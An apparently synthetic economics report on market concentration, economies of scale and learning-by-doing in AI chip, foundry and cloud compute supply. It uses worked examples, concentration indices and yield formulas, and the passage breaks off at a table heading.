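# Path Dependence and Scale Economies in the Supply of AI Training Compute

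## Training compute, its suppliers and the idea of path dependence

Training compute is the computing work that goes into training an AI model, together with the chips and data centres that perform it. A few firms supply most of it. The American company Nvidia designs most of the chips, factories in Taiwan make nearly all of the most advanced ones, and five American companies own about seven tenths of the world's AI computing power. Economists have long asked why positions like these arise and whether they last. One possible answer is path dependence, which means that the outcome depends on the order of past events as well as on present costs and tastes. A supplier that gets ahead early sells more, which lowers its costs, and the lower costs attract more customers. The other possible answer is that the leader has the best product and would have led anyway, which looks much the same from the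 outside.

### From a chip design to a training run

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) divides an AI model's life into two main phases, development and deployment. During development, engineers train the model by running huge amounts of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Training takes more computation than any other part of development. During deployment, the finished model responds to users, often as many copies running at once. Engineers call this inference.

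A large training run needs thousands of chips working as one system, or cluster, so developers usually put them close together and link them with fast networks. Inference breaks up into separate requests and can run on a wider range of chips, as the Indian business newspaper Mint noted in August 2026. Many chips can do either job, though, and owners seldom publish the split. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about evenly between research and inference. In 2024 research took the larger share, and most of that went to experiments rather than final training runs. Figures for "AI compute" therefore include much besides training.

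The chips are accelerators, which are specialised for AI arithmetic. Nvidia's are GPUs (graphics processing units), which were first made for computer games. Nvidia's engineers design the circuit with specialised software. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends the design to a foundry, a firm that makes chips designed by others. For its leading products, that foundry is TSMC in Taiwan. There, lithography machines use light to print the circuit onto a silicon wafer, layer by layer. The finest patterns need extreme ultraviolet light, and only ASML, a Dutch company, builds machines that use it. A leading-edge plant costs tens of billions of dollars. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, point out that a foundry also needs hard-to-copy expertise before enough of its chips come out usable.

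The processor also needs high-bandwidth memory, stacks of fast memory chips that sit beside it and feed it data. SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States make this memory. Advanced packaging then joins the processor and memory into one unit, mostly through a TSMC process called CoWoS. A shortage of wafers, memory or packaging can delay the finished accelerator, and Epoch AI estimates the supply of each separately.

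Server makers such as Dell and Supermicro build the accelerators into racks, and a data-centre owner installs the racks with power, cooling and networking. Sometimes the AI developer owns the data centre. Often the owner is a hyperscaler, one of the few firms that own cloud data centres on the largest scale, and the developer rents computing capacity from it by the GPU-hour or under a long contract with a minimum spend.

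Custom chips take much the same route. Large users such as Google and Amazon design them at first for their own data centres, and Google develops its TPU with the American chip firm Broadcom. TSMC supplies both Nvidia and its rivals, according to Hindustan Times' *Nvidia's rivals, from AMD to Google* (2026), so TSMC could remain the leading foundry even if another company overtook Nvidia in chip design.

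### Who leads, and in what

Nvidia leads in AI chips, but Google owns the most AI computing power. Nvidia sells most of the chips it designs, and Epoch AI attributes about half of Nvidia's data-centre revenue to the hyperscalers. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) credits Google with about a quarter of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. That is equivalent to some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips, with Google's own TPUs accounting for almost 4 million of them. By Epoch AI's count, the five big American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71 percent of the world total, up from 63 percent in early 2024.

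The companies that use compute are also not always the ones that own it. OpenAI probably used more compute than any other frontier developer at the end of 2025, about 1.7 million H100-equivalents against 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, though the margins of error overlap widely. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), nearly all of OpenAI's capacity belonged to cloud firms, mainly Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave. Anthropic rented mostly from Amazon and Google, even though Google trains competing models. In 2026 Elon Musk's xAI, another competitor, agreed to rent Anthropic its entire Colossus 1 data center, about 300,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) values the deal at up to $15 billion a year, including part of a second site.

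Countries rank differently depending on whether one counts the hardware they host, the hardware owned by firms they control, or the hardware they make. American firms lead in design and ownership, but Taiwan accounts for 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication, according to Akimitsu's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), and the Netherlands has the only maker of the most advanced lithography machines. Carpinelli and colleagues cite estimates that the United States hosts roughly half of the world's data-centre capacity, including capacity not used for AI, and American cloud firms also build abroad. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of AI computing power at the end of 2025, excluding smuggled chips and capacity that they rent overseas.

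Even the ranking of chip designers depends on the country. In China, where American export controls limit what Nvidia may sell, Nvidia had 34 percent of accelerator shipments in the first half of 2026 and Huawei had 28 percent, according to figures from the research firm IDC reported in The Standard's *Nvidia's China AI-chip share falls as Huawei closes gap, report finds*.

### How concentrated each layer is

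Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, or HHI. One takes each supplier's market share in percent, squares it and adds up the squares:

HHI = s₁² + s₂² + … + sₙ²

A monopoly scores 100² = 10,000 on the index. High-bandwidth memory has three suppliers, with shares of about 57, 22 and 21 percent, so its score is 57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174. American antitrust agencies treat a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here 2.4. The table's shares and indices come from Akimitsu, who compiled them as of July 2026, mostly from 2025 market figures.

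| Layer | Leading share | HHI | Equivalent number of equal firms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud infrastructure | 63% (top three firms) | 1,410 | 7.1 |
| Chip-design software | 74% (top three firms) | 2,030 | 4.9 |
| High-bandwidth memory | about 57% (top firm) | 4,174 | 2.4 |
| Advanced packaging | 90% (TSMC) | 8,100 | 1.2 |
| Leading-edge lithography | 100% (ASML) | 10,000 | 1.0 |
| Accelerators | 86% (one firm) | not available | |
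| Leading-edge logic fabrication | 92% (Taiwan) | not available | |

Concentration is mild among firms that rent out computing power and severe among those that make the hardware. The cloud figure needs some care because it is based on revenue from all kinds of cloud services and omits clusters that firms such as Meta build for themselves. Epoch AI's ownership estimates allow a rough check. If Google holds 25 percent and the other four hyperscalers split their combined 46 percent equally, the index for AI clusters is at least about 1,150. A less equal split would raise it, and the true figure could be well above this minimum. Akimitsu also cautions that a high index does not prove that firms can raise prices, which depends on how easily others can enter the market and how strong the buyers are.

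### Why estimates of Nvidia's share disagree

The table has no index for accelerators, and even the leading supplier's share is disputed. Recent published estimates of Nvidia's share range from about 62 to 92 percent, mostly because they count different things.

Estimates of Nvidia's share differ partly because they count different chips. Nvidia shipped 3.76 million of the 3.85 million data-centre GPUs sold in 2023, or 98 percent, according to figures from the research firm TechInsights relayed by the news site TheCCPress. The same site gives about 92 percent for 2025, counting some custom chips, though this figure is second-hand and deserves less weight. Mint put Nvidia at roughly 90 percent of the accelerator market in August 2026. *Tržišni udjeli prihoda od AI-ja i podatkovnih centara*, in the Croatian magazine Bug, gives 86 percent for the end of 2025, but it compares Nvidia's revenue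 only with that of Intel and AMD, leaving out Google and Amazon. In 2021, when that series begins, Intel had more than two thirds and Nvidia about a quarter, which shows how quickly a dominant share can be lost. The 92 percent that Kundu reports in *Nvidia dominates discrete GPU market with 92% share* is for a different market, graphics boards for personal computers.

The larger difference is between money and computing power. To add up different chips, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* divides each chip's peak 8-bit performance by the H100's. On that measure, Nvidia supplied 65.5 percent of the computing power that five leading designers shipped in the last quarter of 2025, according to Voronoi's *The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*. In April to June 2026, Nvidia's share was 62.5 percent and Google's was 25.4 percent, according to Hindustan Times. The three-point fall is weak evidence of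 a real decline, because the upper end of most of Epoch AI's uncertainty intervals is about twice the lower end.

Google's TPUs look much smaller next to Nvidia's chips when measured in dollars than when measured in computing power, and prices explain most of the gap. Epoch AI estimates that Google paid roughly $12 to 13 billion for TPUs in 2025, about 6 percent of Nvidia's data-centre revenue of around $200 billion. In the last quarter of that year, Google's chips added a third as much computing power as Nvidia's. Nvidia's revenue includes a profit margin of about 75 percent, while Google buys its TPUs from supply partners such as Broadcom. Google recorded no TPU sales until it began selling them to others, so a tally of chip revenue either omits them or counts them at the supplier's price.

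Measured concentration depends heavily on whether shares are calculated by revenue or by computing power. Nvidia's 86 percent share of revenue alone adds about 7,400 to the concentration index, while Voronoi's shares by computing power give a total of about 4,800. Computing power is the better measure of who can train large models, though it is based on chip specifications rather than performance in use. Epoch AI considers the conversion to computing power most accurate for training, where arithmetic speed is usually the limit. Revenue is the better guide to who can pay for the next generation of chips. Nvidia is first by either measure, but only the computing-power figures show a large second supplier.

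### When history matters

These shares do not explain why the leader is ahead. Path dependence usually requires something that gives an already large supplier an advantage. The most familiar example is economies of scale, where average cost falls as output rises. These economies are internal if they depend on the firm's own output, as when a designer spreads the cost of one chip design over more chips. They are external if they depend on the output of a whole industry or region, as when many plants in one place support a common pool of engineers and parts suppliers.

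In a hypothetical market, ten AI labs each need one cluster and can order it from maker A or maker B. With n customers, A charges each lab 30 − n million dollars and B charges 28 − n million, so every order lowers a maker's price to all its customers by $1 million, and B is cheaper when both have the same number of customers. If all ten labs buy from A, each pays $20 million, and a lab that switched to B alone would pay $27 million, so it stays. If all ten buy from B, each pays $18 million, and a lab that switched to A alone would pay $29 million, so it stays too. Economists call this multiple equilibria, meaning that two or more stable outcomes are consistent with the same technology, tastes and resources.

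Suppose the labs order one after another, each considering only that day's price. If both makers are open from the beginning, the first lab chooses B, which charges 27 while A charges 29, and the rest follow. If A opens earlier and signs three labs before B arrives, the fourth lab can pay 26 at A or 27 at B, so it chooses A, as does every lab after it. This is path dependence, because the three early orders determine which maker the later labs choose. The result is also a lock-in, a state in which a lead persists because no buyer or rival gains by moving first, even if all would gain by moving together. In this example, each lab would save $2 million if all ten moved to B.

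Economies of scale do not always lock buyers in. If each order lowered the price by only $100,000, ten labs at A would pay $29 million each, but a single lab could move to B and pay $27.9 million, so A's head start would not last. Large buyers also weaken lock-in. In the original example, a customer with nine of the ten orders could leave A alone and pay $19 million per cluster instead of $20 million. This matters for Nvidia, whose biggest customers are few and very large.

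Persistence is a weaker idea than any of these, meaning only that the same supplier stays in the lead, for whatever reason. If A charged 15 − n from the start, a lab would leave B for A even if the other nine stayed with B, because it would pay 14 instead of 18. A would end up with all ten orders regardless of which supplier opened first. Someone who knew only that A had all ten orders this year and last could not tell this market from the locked-in one.

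The supply of training compute is path dependent if a different early history would have produced a different leader today. A high market share does not settle whether that is true, even if it has lasted for years. Showing path dependence takes evidence that the benefits of scale were strong enough to outweigh a rival's advantages, and that the leader won its early orders partly through timing or luck, not just a better product. Chips, clusters and countries each need a separate test, since whatever brought Nvidia its first AI customers may have had nothing to do with why the chip factories are in Taiwan.

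## Fixed costs and economies of scale

Designing an AI chip costs about the same whether the designer goes on to sell ten thousand of them or five million. Economists call an expense like this a fixed cost. If F is the fixed cost, Q the number of units sold and c the cost of making each unit, average cost is:

AC = F/Q + c

As sales rise, F/Q shrinks and average cost falls towards c. A larger supplier therefore has a lower average cost than a smaller one, even if its engineers are no better. Whether that is enough to drive the smaller one out of the market depends a good deal on the price.

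### A leader and a smaller rival

Suppose a chip generation costs $5 billion to develop and $8,000 a unit to make. A leader that sells 5 million units needs to recover $1,000 of development cost on each, so its average cost is $9,000. A rival that sells 500,000 needs to recover $10,000 on each, so its average cost is $18,000, twice the leader's.

At a price of $30,000, the rival makes $12,000 a unit, or $6 billion in total, enough to pay for another generation. At $15,000, it loses $3,000 a unit, or $1.5 billion in total. The leader is profitable at both prices, making $105 billion at the higher and $30 billion at the lower. Scale therefore excludes the rival only if the leader sets a low price. If its sales stayed at 5 million units, the leader would give up $75 billion of profit to remove a competitor with only $15 billion of revenue. Cheaper chips would attract more buyers and recover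 some of that profit, but the leader would still need to expect large gains later to justify the price cut.

The rival would keep selling its current generation of chips for a time. Its $5 billion is a sunk cost, which it cannot recover by leaving, and each chip sold at $15,000 still brings in $7,000 more than it costs to make. But the rival could not then pay for the next generation. A newcomer that foresees this will not spend the $5 billion. Its decision to enter depends on the price it expects after it arrives, which may be lower than today's.

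Nvidia charges close to the higher price in the example. Mint put Nvidia's best accelerators at about $30,000 each in August 2026, and some large customers were hearing then that servers built around them would soon cost over 15 percent more. In the example, the leader's gross margin (the share of the price left after the cost of making the unit) is 73 percent at $30,000 and 47 percent at $15,000. Nvidia's was 74.8 percent in the quarter that ended in October 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). Mint estimates that the margins of Nvidia's nearest rivals are roughly 20 percentage points lower, which is still comfortable, so scale alone does not shut smaller designers out at these prices.

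Nvidia could cut prices later because its margins are large. In the quarter that ended in July 2026, it reported operating expenses of $8.2 billion on revenue of $96.2 billion, and it kept about 66 cents of each dollar of revenue as operating income. At the same volume, it could have cut prices by nearly two thirds before making an operating loss. A cut of that size would bring a $30,000 chip down to about $10,000. Lower prices raise the number of units a firm must sell to break even, which is its fixed costs divided by the difference between the price and the cost of each unit. For example, a firm with fixed costs of $5 billion and a unit cost of $8,000 would have to sell about 227,000 units at $30,000, 714,000 at $15,000 or 2.5 million at $10,000.

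### How large the fixed cost really is

The example's unit cost is realistic. Epoch AI's *NVIDIA's B200 costs around $6,400 to produce, with memory accounting for half* estimates that memory makes up about $2,900 of this Blackwell-generation chip's manufacturing cost, advanced packaging $1,100, and the processor itself less than 15 percent. The volume is realistic too, since Epoch AI assumes total shipments of 4.5 to 5 million Blackwell units. NBC Miami reported that the four largest cloud companies had already bought 3.6 million Blackwell GPUs by March 2025. That is 1.8 million units, because Nvidia counts each unit as two GPUs.

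Development cost is much less certain. In 2024 Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, put the research budget for Blackwell at "probably something like $10 billion", according to The FPS Review. The chip designer Jim Keller thought $1 billion would have been enough if Nvidia had used standard Ethernet networking, according to TweakTown's *Jim Keller laughs at $10B R&D cost for NVIDIA Blackwell*. Neither figure comes with a breakdown. The table combines them with Epoch AI's unit cost of $6,400.

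| Development cost | Average cost at 5 million units | Average cost at 500,000 units |
|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $6,600 | $8,400 |
| $5 billion | $7,400 | $16,400 |
| $10 billion | $8,400 | $26,400 |

The small rival covers its costs at a price of $30,000 in every row, though only barely in the last. If Keller is right, Nvidia's scale is little threat to it even at $10,000. Huang's figure is easier to believe if it covers software and networking as well as the chip. Software is also a fixed cost, since programmers have to write it however few chips the company sells. A rival that wants to match Nvidia's whole system has to pay for all of it.

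### Where average cost is still falling

Average cost still falls with output in chip design, mainly for the smaller firms. In manufacturing it falls until a plant is full, and in large training clusters it is probably close to flat. Minimum efficient scale is the smallest output at which average cost is near its lowest. If average cost is F/Q + c, where F is fixed cost, Q is output and c is marginal cost, it keeps falling as output grows, so "near" needs a cut-off. If the cut-off is 10 percent above c, minimum efficient scale is 10F/c.

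For the example's chip design, minimum efficient scale is 6.25 million units, more than even the leader sells. Still, doubling the leader's sales to 10 million would cut its average cost by only $500, from $9,000 to $8,500, while doubling the rival's sales to 1 million would cut its average cost by $5,000, from $18,000 to $13,000. If both firms doubled their sales, the cost gap between them would halve, from $9,000 to $4,500. With Epoch AI's unit cost, minimum efficient scale is about 1.6 million units on Keller's development figure and 16 million on Huang's, so the number of firms that could reach it is just as uncertain.

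Chipmakers have to add factory capacity in large increments. *Semiconductors and Modern Industrial Policy* (Bown and Wang, 2024) puts the cost of a new leading-edge plant at around $20 billion. If such a plant lasts five years and can process 400,000 wafers a year, building and equipping it costs $10,000 per wafer at full capacity and $20,000 at half capacity. Epoch AI estimates that a wafer on the process used for the B200 costs $17,000. At that price, a half-empty plant would lose money even before paying for staff or materials.

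A foundry also has to pay to develop each new manufacturing process, and it can spread that cost over several plants. TSMC earned 74 percent of its 2025 wafer revenue from its more advanced processes (labelled 7 nanometres and below), according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). A foundry with fewer advanced orders has to recover similar development costs from fewer wafers.

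These savings take time. When existing plants are full, a sudden increase in orders raises costs because builders and toolmakers charge more for faster work. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, assumes that computing capacity can expand substantially in just under two years without extreme costs, but that faster expansion quickly becomes very expensive. It uses an exponent of 4 for the cost of adjustment, compared with 2 for ordinary capital. If the cost were a simple power of the pace of expansion, doubling the pace would multiply it by 16 instead of 4. The exponent is an assumption, with a range of 3 to 5, but it helps correct formulas in which more output always lowers cost.

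The largest cost of a training cluster is its accelerators, and this cost rises almost in proportion to the cluster's size. At $30,000 each, 100,000 accelerators cost $3 billion. Carpinelli and colleagues list the other costs as land, buildings, power, cooling, networking, security and the software that lets customers rent capacity. Suppose the fixed costs among these come to $500 million for a site, and everything else, including the accelerators, costs $45,000 per accelerator. The average cost per accelerator is then $95,000 with 10,000 accelerators, $50,000 with 100,000 and $46,000 with 500,000. On these invented but plausible figures, minimum efficient scale is about 110,000 accelerators, far fewer than any hyperscaler owns.

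Very large sites may even cost more per chip, because bigger networks need more layers of switches and, as Akimitsu notes, the electricity grid cannot connect new supply quickly. Scale also limits which jobs a cloud company can host. Frontier developers commonly train on tens of thousands of GPUs at once, while one copy of the finished model needs only a few dozen to run. A cloud company with 5,000 GPUs might rent them out at a competitive price and still be unable to host a frontier training run. In *A Competition Policy for Cloud and AI* (2025), CERRE expects smaller cloud companies to have more opportunities as customers shift towards inference and fine-tuning, which adjusts an existing model with a little extra training.

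Nvidia's sales give some support to this. Tom's Hardware reports that in the quarter to October 2026, Nvidia's data-centre revenue from hyperscalers rose 71 percent from a year earlier to $60.1 billion, while revenue from smaller AI clouds, industrial companies and other businesses rose 195 percent to $47.5 billion. This growth shows that the non-hyperscale buyers can still enter the market, but it does not prove that they can match the hyperscalers' costs, because many of them are spending borrowed or investors' money.

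### When firms compete by spending more

The discussion so far has taken the fixed cost as given, but firms choose it in the theory that economist John Sutton developed in the 1990s and reviewed in *Market Structure* (2007). *Vertical Product Differentiation and Competition in the Supermarket Industry* (Ellickson, 2000) describes the theory as a two-stage game. Firms first decide whether to enter and how much to sink into investments such as research, plants or advertising, and then they compete on price.

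Sutton calls the sunk cost of entry exogenous when technology alone determines it. In a larger market, more firms can then recover that cost, and there is no lower limit on the biggest firm's share. The sunk cost is endogenous when firms can spend more to make a product that buyers will pay more for. A larger market then raises the reward for having the best product, so firms spend more on quality. Because the cost of keeping up rises with the market, growth does not necessarily let in more firms.

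Sutton's non-fragmentation theorem puts a lower bound on the largest firm's market share. Suppose a firm that spends K times as much as any rival will earn at least a fraction δ of the market's total sales, before subtracting what it spent. Then the largest firm's share cannot stay below δ/K, however big the market is.

Suppose a market has sales of $100 billion, K is 2 and δ is 0.2. If the largest firm had only 5 percent of sales, no firm could afford to sink more than $5 billion. A newcomer could spend $10 billion and earn at least $20 billion, so this fragmented market would not last. If the largest firm had 10 percent, it could sink up to $10 billion. A newcomer would then have to spend $20 billion to earn the same $20 billion, so it would have no reason to enter. In a market of $200 billion, every dollar figure doubles and the minimum share is still 10 percent.

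Ellickson uses microchips as an illustration because buyers value speed and capacity, and chipmakers can improve both by investing in better plants without raising the cost of each chip. The evidence comes from other industries. Ellickson found that the combined share of the four largest supermarket firms in American cities had a lower limit of more than 30 percent, however large the city. For small grocery stores, which compete mostly on location, the limit was below 10 percent. Symeonidis found a similar pattern in British manufacturing, where larger markets were less concentrated when sunk costs were exogenous, but this relationship did not hold in industries that spent heavily on research or advertising.

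The theorem gives a minimum for the largest firm's share but does not identify that firm. A leader that spends too little can lose its place to a rival that spends more, however large the leader's early advantage. Endogenous sunk costs could therefore keep the accelerator market concentrated without path dependence. They would make it hard for a firm with little money to enter the market, but would not necessarily protect Nvidia against Google or Amazon.

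### Whether growth makes room for more firms

The opposing view is that the accelerator market is growing fast enough for several firms to reach an efficient size. AMD's chief executive, Lisa Su, expects the market to reach $1.4 trillion in annual sales by 2030, Mint reports. Developing a chip generation at a cost of $10 billion would then take less than 1 percent of one year's market sales. AMD's own data-centre revenue more than doubled to $6.7 billion in a recent quarter. If AMD keeps about 55 cents of each dollar after production costs, in line with Mint's comparison of margins, the business earns $5 billion towards its fixed costs in about four months. Its accelerators alone would take longer, because that revenue includes ordinary server processors.

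In the example, total sales of 5.5 million units, shared equally, could support 24 firms at a price of $30,000, seven at $15,000 and two at $10,000. If the market doubled and development still cost $5 billion, it could support 48, 15 and four firms at those prices. Price affects the number of firms more than the doubling does, and prices tend to fall when more firms compete. Ellickson describes a study of isolated rural markets by Timothy Bresnahan and Peter Reiss, who found that the number of firms grew more slowly than the market until there were three to five firms. After that, further entry no longer made price competition much tougher, and the number of firms grew in proportion to the market.

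Nvidia's accounts allow a rough comparison of Sutton's mechanism with the optimistic view. If competition in quality were absorbing all the growth, fixed spending should rise about as fast as sales. In fiscal 2026, which ended in January 2026, Nvidia's operating expenses rose 42 percent and its revenue 65 percent. In the quarter to July 2026, expenses were up 54 percent from a year earlier and revenue was up 106 percent. Spending rose a lot, as Sutton would predict, but more slowly than revenue. However, operating expenses also include sales and administration, and development spending may catch up, since a chip takes years to design.

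The evidence so far suggests that the market has room for several chip designers, especially at current prices. AMD's revenue and the growing sales of custom chips are stronger evidence of this than the count of 150 companies working on AI chips cited by Mint, because a design in progress has not yet earned anything. Room for several firms is also consistent with Sutton, since a minimum share of 10 percent for the largest firm would allow either ten equal competitors or one very large firm and a few small ones.

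### Why a shared foundry helps smaller designers

A chip designer can benefit from a factory's economies of scale without owning the factory. In 1980 the ten largest chip companies all made their own chips. By 2020 four of the top ten in Bown and Wang's ranking (Qualcomm, Broadcom, Nvidia and Apple) were "fabless" firms that relied on foundries.

Epoch AI's figures show how much of a plant's capacity one generation of chips would use. A B200 contains two pieces of silicon of about 800 square millimetres each. A standard wafer has room for roughly 64 such pieces, enough for about 19 chips if 60 percent of them work. Ignoring packaging losses, the leader's 5 million chips would need about 260,000 wafers, and the rival's 500,000 would need about 26,000. The hypothetical plant described earlier can process 400,000 wafers a year, so the leader's chips would fill it for about eight months and the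 rival's for less than one. Neither company could keep the plant busy for five years with one generation of chips, but a foundry can fill it with orders from both, along with processors for phones and computers.

If each designer instead had to build its own plant and recover $5 billion of the cost from this generation, its fixed cost would rise from $5 billion to $10 billion. The leader's average cost would rise from $9,000 to $10,000 and the rival's from $18,000 to $28,000, less a small saving on foundry charges. The gap between them would double, and the rival would barely cover its costs at a price of $30,000.

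The foundry's economies of scale are internal to TSMC, but for its customers they work like external ones. When Nvidia orders more wafers, it helps pay for the plants and processes that AMD and Google also use, and it adds to the production experience that TSMC applies to their chips, so the savings are not exclusive to Nvidia. Much the same is true of memory. Nvidia's annual report lists the same three big manufacturers that supply its competitors.

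A large customer still has some advantages. Epoch AI notes that memory prices vary with volume and contract length, so Nvidia may have a lower c as well as a lower F/Q. Epoch also estimates that Nvidia takes 63 to 70 percent of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity. A rival willing to pay the same price may have to wait if Nvidia has reserved the supply. Sharing a foundry doesn't help a company that wants to compete with TSMC itself. That company has to fill a $20 billion plant while TSMC gets most of the orders that could fill it.

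### The separate returns of AI developers

An AI developer has its own economies of scale. It trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for, so training is a fixed cost and inference is a cost per unit of output. Epoch AI argues that these economies of scale are stronger than the average-cost formula F/Q + c implies, because extra training also makes every copy more productive.

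Let T be the compute spent on training and I the compute spent on inference. Doubling I doubles output, because the developer can run twice as many copies of the same model. Developers can also trade one kind of compute for the other. A model trained with more compute may reach the same performance with less work at each use. If ten times more training lets a developer cut inference by a factor of 10ᵃ, output is proportional to:

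I × Tᵃ

A developer that doubles both its training compute (T) and its inference compute (I) multiplies its output by 2 × 2ᵃ. Epoch AI has estimated that a is around 1, with a lot of uncertainty, so twice the compute would produce about four times the output. The trade-off between training and inference compute holds only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten, and revenue grows less than output if the extra output lowers its price.

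These returns go to the developer using the compute, whether it owns or rents its chips and whether Nvidia or Google designed them. They do not lower the cost of making an accelerator or running a data centre, but they can change the market for suppliers by giving developers a reason to want larger clusters and place larger orders.

OECD's *Artificial Intelligence Markets* (2026) finds that the number of developers at the frontier, judged by both quality and price, rose from two to eight in three years, despite high entry costs. Chip designers and cloud companies that compete with Nvidia or the hyperscalers therefore have several possible large customers rather than a single dominant buyer, and winning even one of these customers could bring enough volume to cut their average costs sharply.

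## Learning from production

A chipmaker's average cost falls when it spreads its fixed cost over more units. The cost of making each unit can fall too, because engineers and machine operators get better at a process they have run many times. Economists call this learning by doing. It differs from ordinary economies of scale because it depends on everything a firm has made so far, not only on what it makes this year. Two factories with the same equipment and the same orders can have different costs because one of them started earlier, so learning is a possible source of path dependence.

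### How experience raises yield

In a chip factory, learning mostly takes the form of a higher yield, the share of chips that work. Irwin and Klenow (1994), in *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry*, note that as much as 90 percent of a new chip's output can be faulty, and that this can drop below 10 percent with experience. A factory spends about the same on a wafer whether or not the chips on it work, so the working chips have to bear the whole cost. Appleyard, Hatch and Mowery (1996), in *Managing the Development and Transfer of Process Technologies*, write this as:

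cost per working chip = W / (x × y)

The cost of a working chip is W/(xy), where W is the cost of processing a wafer, x is the number of chips on it and y is the yield. If yield drops by a fifth, the cost of a working chip rises by a quarter, because 1/0.8 = 1.25.

According to Epoch AI's figures, a $17,000 wafer has room for about 64 of the large pieces of silicon that go into Nvidia's B200 chip. Each working piece costs $885 at a yield of 30 percent, $443 at 60 percent and $295 at 90 percent.

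Large chips gain the most from learning. If defects land on the wafer at random, with an average of D per square centimetre, the share of chips of area A that escape them is roughly:

y = e^(−D × A)

A yield of 60 percent on pieces of 8 square centimetres implies about 0.064 defects per square centimetre. The same process would yield 94 percent on a phone chip of 1 square centimetre. Halving the defects would raise the large piece's yield to 77 percent and cut its cost by 23 percent. It would raise the phone chip's yield to 97 percent and cut its cost by only 3 percent. Designers can reduce the difference by adding spare circuits, but AI accelerators remain among the chips most sensitive to defects.

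Even so, the processor is a small part of an accelerator's cost. A B200 has two of these pieces, so raising the yield from 60 to 90 percent would save about $295 per accelerator, less than 5 percent of its $6,400 production cost. The effect on supply is larger, since the same wafers would provide 50 percent more chips.

Engineers find these improvements largely by trial and error. At a workshop recorded in the National Research Council's *Measuring and Sustaining the New Economy* (2002), the economist David Mowery described Intel's "copy exactly" rule. When Intel moved a process to another plant, it reproduced details as small as the length of the pipes, because its engineers did not understand the process well enough to know which details mattered.

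Hatch and Mowery (1998), in *Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing*, found that yields rise through deliberate work to improve them, not automatically with production. Managers can speed up learning on one process by assigning more engineers to it, but this slows progress on the plant's other processes. Cumulative output is therefore only a proxy for experience, and a firm with few orders but many good engineers may learn faster than its output suggests.

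### The learning curve

The usual formula for the cost of a unit is:

c = c₀ × H^g

H is experience, measured in the simplest case by the number of units the firm has made so far. The cost of the first unit is c₀, and g is a negative number that sets how fast cost falls. Doubling H multiplies cost by 2^g, so the learning rate is 1 − 2^g. For a learning rate of 20 percent, g is log₂(0.8), or about −0.32.

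If the first unit costs $100 and each doubling of cumulative production cuts unit cost by 20 percent, the second unit costs $80, the fourth $64, the eighth $51 and the thousandth about $11. Going from 1 million units to 2 million cuts unit cost by the same percentage as going from 1,000 to 2,000, but takes a thousand times as much production. A newcomer can therefore cut its costs quickly at first.

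The formula has no lower limit on cost, but yield cannot rise above 100 percent. Raising yield from 10 to 90 percent cuts the cost of a working chip to a ninth, as much as a 20 percent learning rate would in about ten doublings. Raising it from 60 to 100 percent cuts the cost by 40 percent, equal to little more than two doublings. After that, further savings must come from other sources, such as faster machines or cheaper materials, so the curve probably fits the early life of a process better than its later years.

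### Evidence from memory chips

For years the standard learning rate for chips was 28 percent. Irwin and Klenow traced that figure to a 1974 magazine article and a 1979 government study, which compared average prices with total output. Price is a poor guide to cost because a chip's first producer can charge a large markup that shrinks as competitors enter the market.

Irwin and Klenow had better data. They used quarterly shipments by 32 firms from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations of DRAM, the main working memory in computers. They had no figures for each firm's costs, so they worked them out from prices and market shares. In their model, a firm with a larger share must have lower costs:

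cost = price × (1 − s/e)

The firm's market share is s, and e, set at 1.8, measures how strongly buyers respond to price. At a price of $10, a firm with 18 percent of the market has a cost of $9, and one with 36 percent has a cost of $8. This cost is net of the future savings from making one more chip, since a firm may accept a low price now to gain experience.

They then estimated how much each source of output adds to a firm's experience:

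H = own output + d × output of rivals at home + f × output of firms abroad

A firm learns only from its own production if d and f are both 0, and as much from a rival's chip as from its own if both are 1. Values in between measure the spillover, the part of one producer's learning that also lowers its rivals' costs.

The learning rate averaged 20 percent. The spillover weights averaged 0.28 for domestic rivals and 0.32 for foreign ones, so a firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. Learning spilled over about as much between countries as within them. Japanese firms were taking the memory market from American firms during these years, but Irwin and Klenow found no sign that the Japanese firms learned faster.

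Most of a firm's experience could still come from its rivals, because together they make much more than it does. If a firm makes 10 percent of world output, and each unit its rivals make counts 0.3 times as much as one of its own, it gets 10 units of experience from its own production and 27 from theirs, which is nearly three quarters of the total.

The average learning rate is more reliable than the rates for individual chip generations. Cumulative output and time always rise together, so it is hard to separate learning from general technical progress. When Irwin and Klenow added a time trend, the average fell only to 18 percent, but the rate for 1-megabit chips fell from 18.4 to 1.3 percent and the rate for 4-megabit chips rose from 18.7 to 31.5 percent. The spillover weights are also uncertain, ranging from about 0.2 to 0.4 depending on the value of e. Some of the measured spillover may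 be knowledge that firms paid for by hiring a rival's engineers or setting up joint ventures.

### Evidence from foundries

Foundries, rather than memory makers, produce AI processors. Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues (2026) studied foundries in *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector*, using 17,089 survey responses from chip designers that bought wafers between 2004 and 2019. Each response gives the price, number and technical features of the wafers, and the country of the foundry. The survey covers about a fifth of the wafers that designers without factories bought worldwide, and the analysis excludes memory chips.

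Their equation separates three sources of experience with a technology, which they define by the size of the wafer and of the features on the chip:

H = 1 + own output of this technology + α × own output of other technologies + μ × other suppliers' output of this technology

They estimated it three times, adding one source at a time.

| What a supplier can learn from | g | α | μ | Learning rate |
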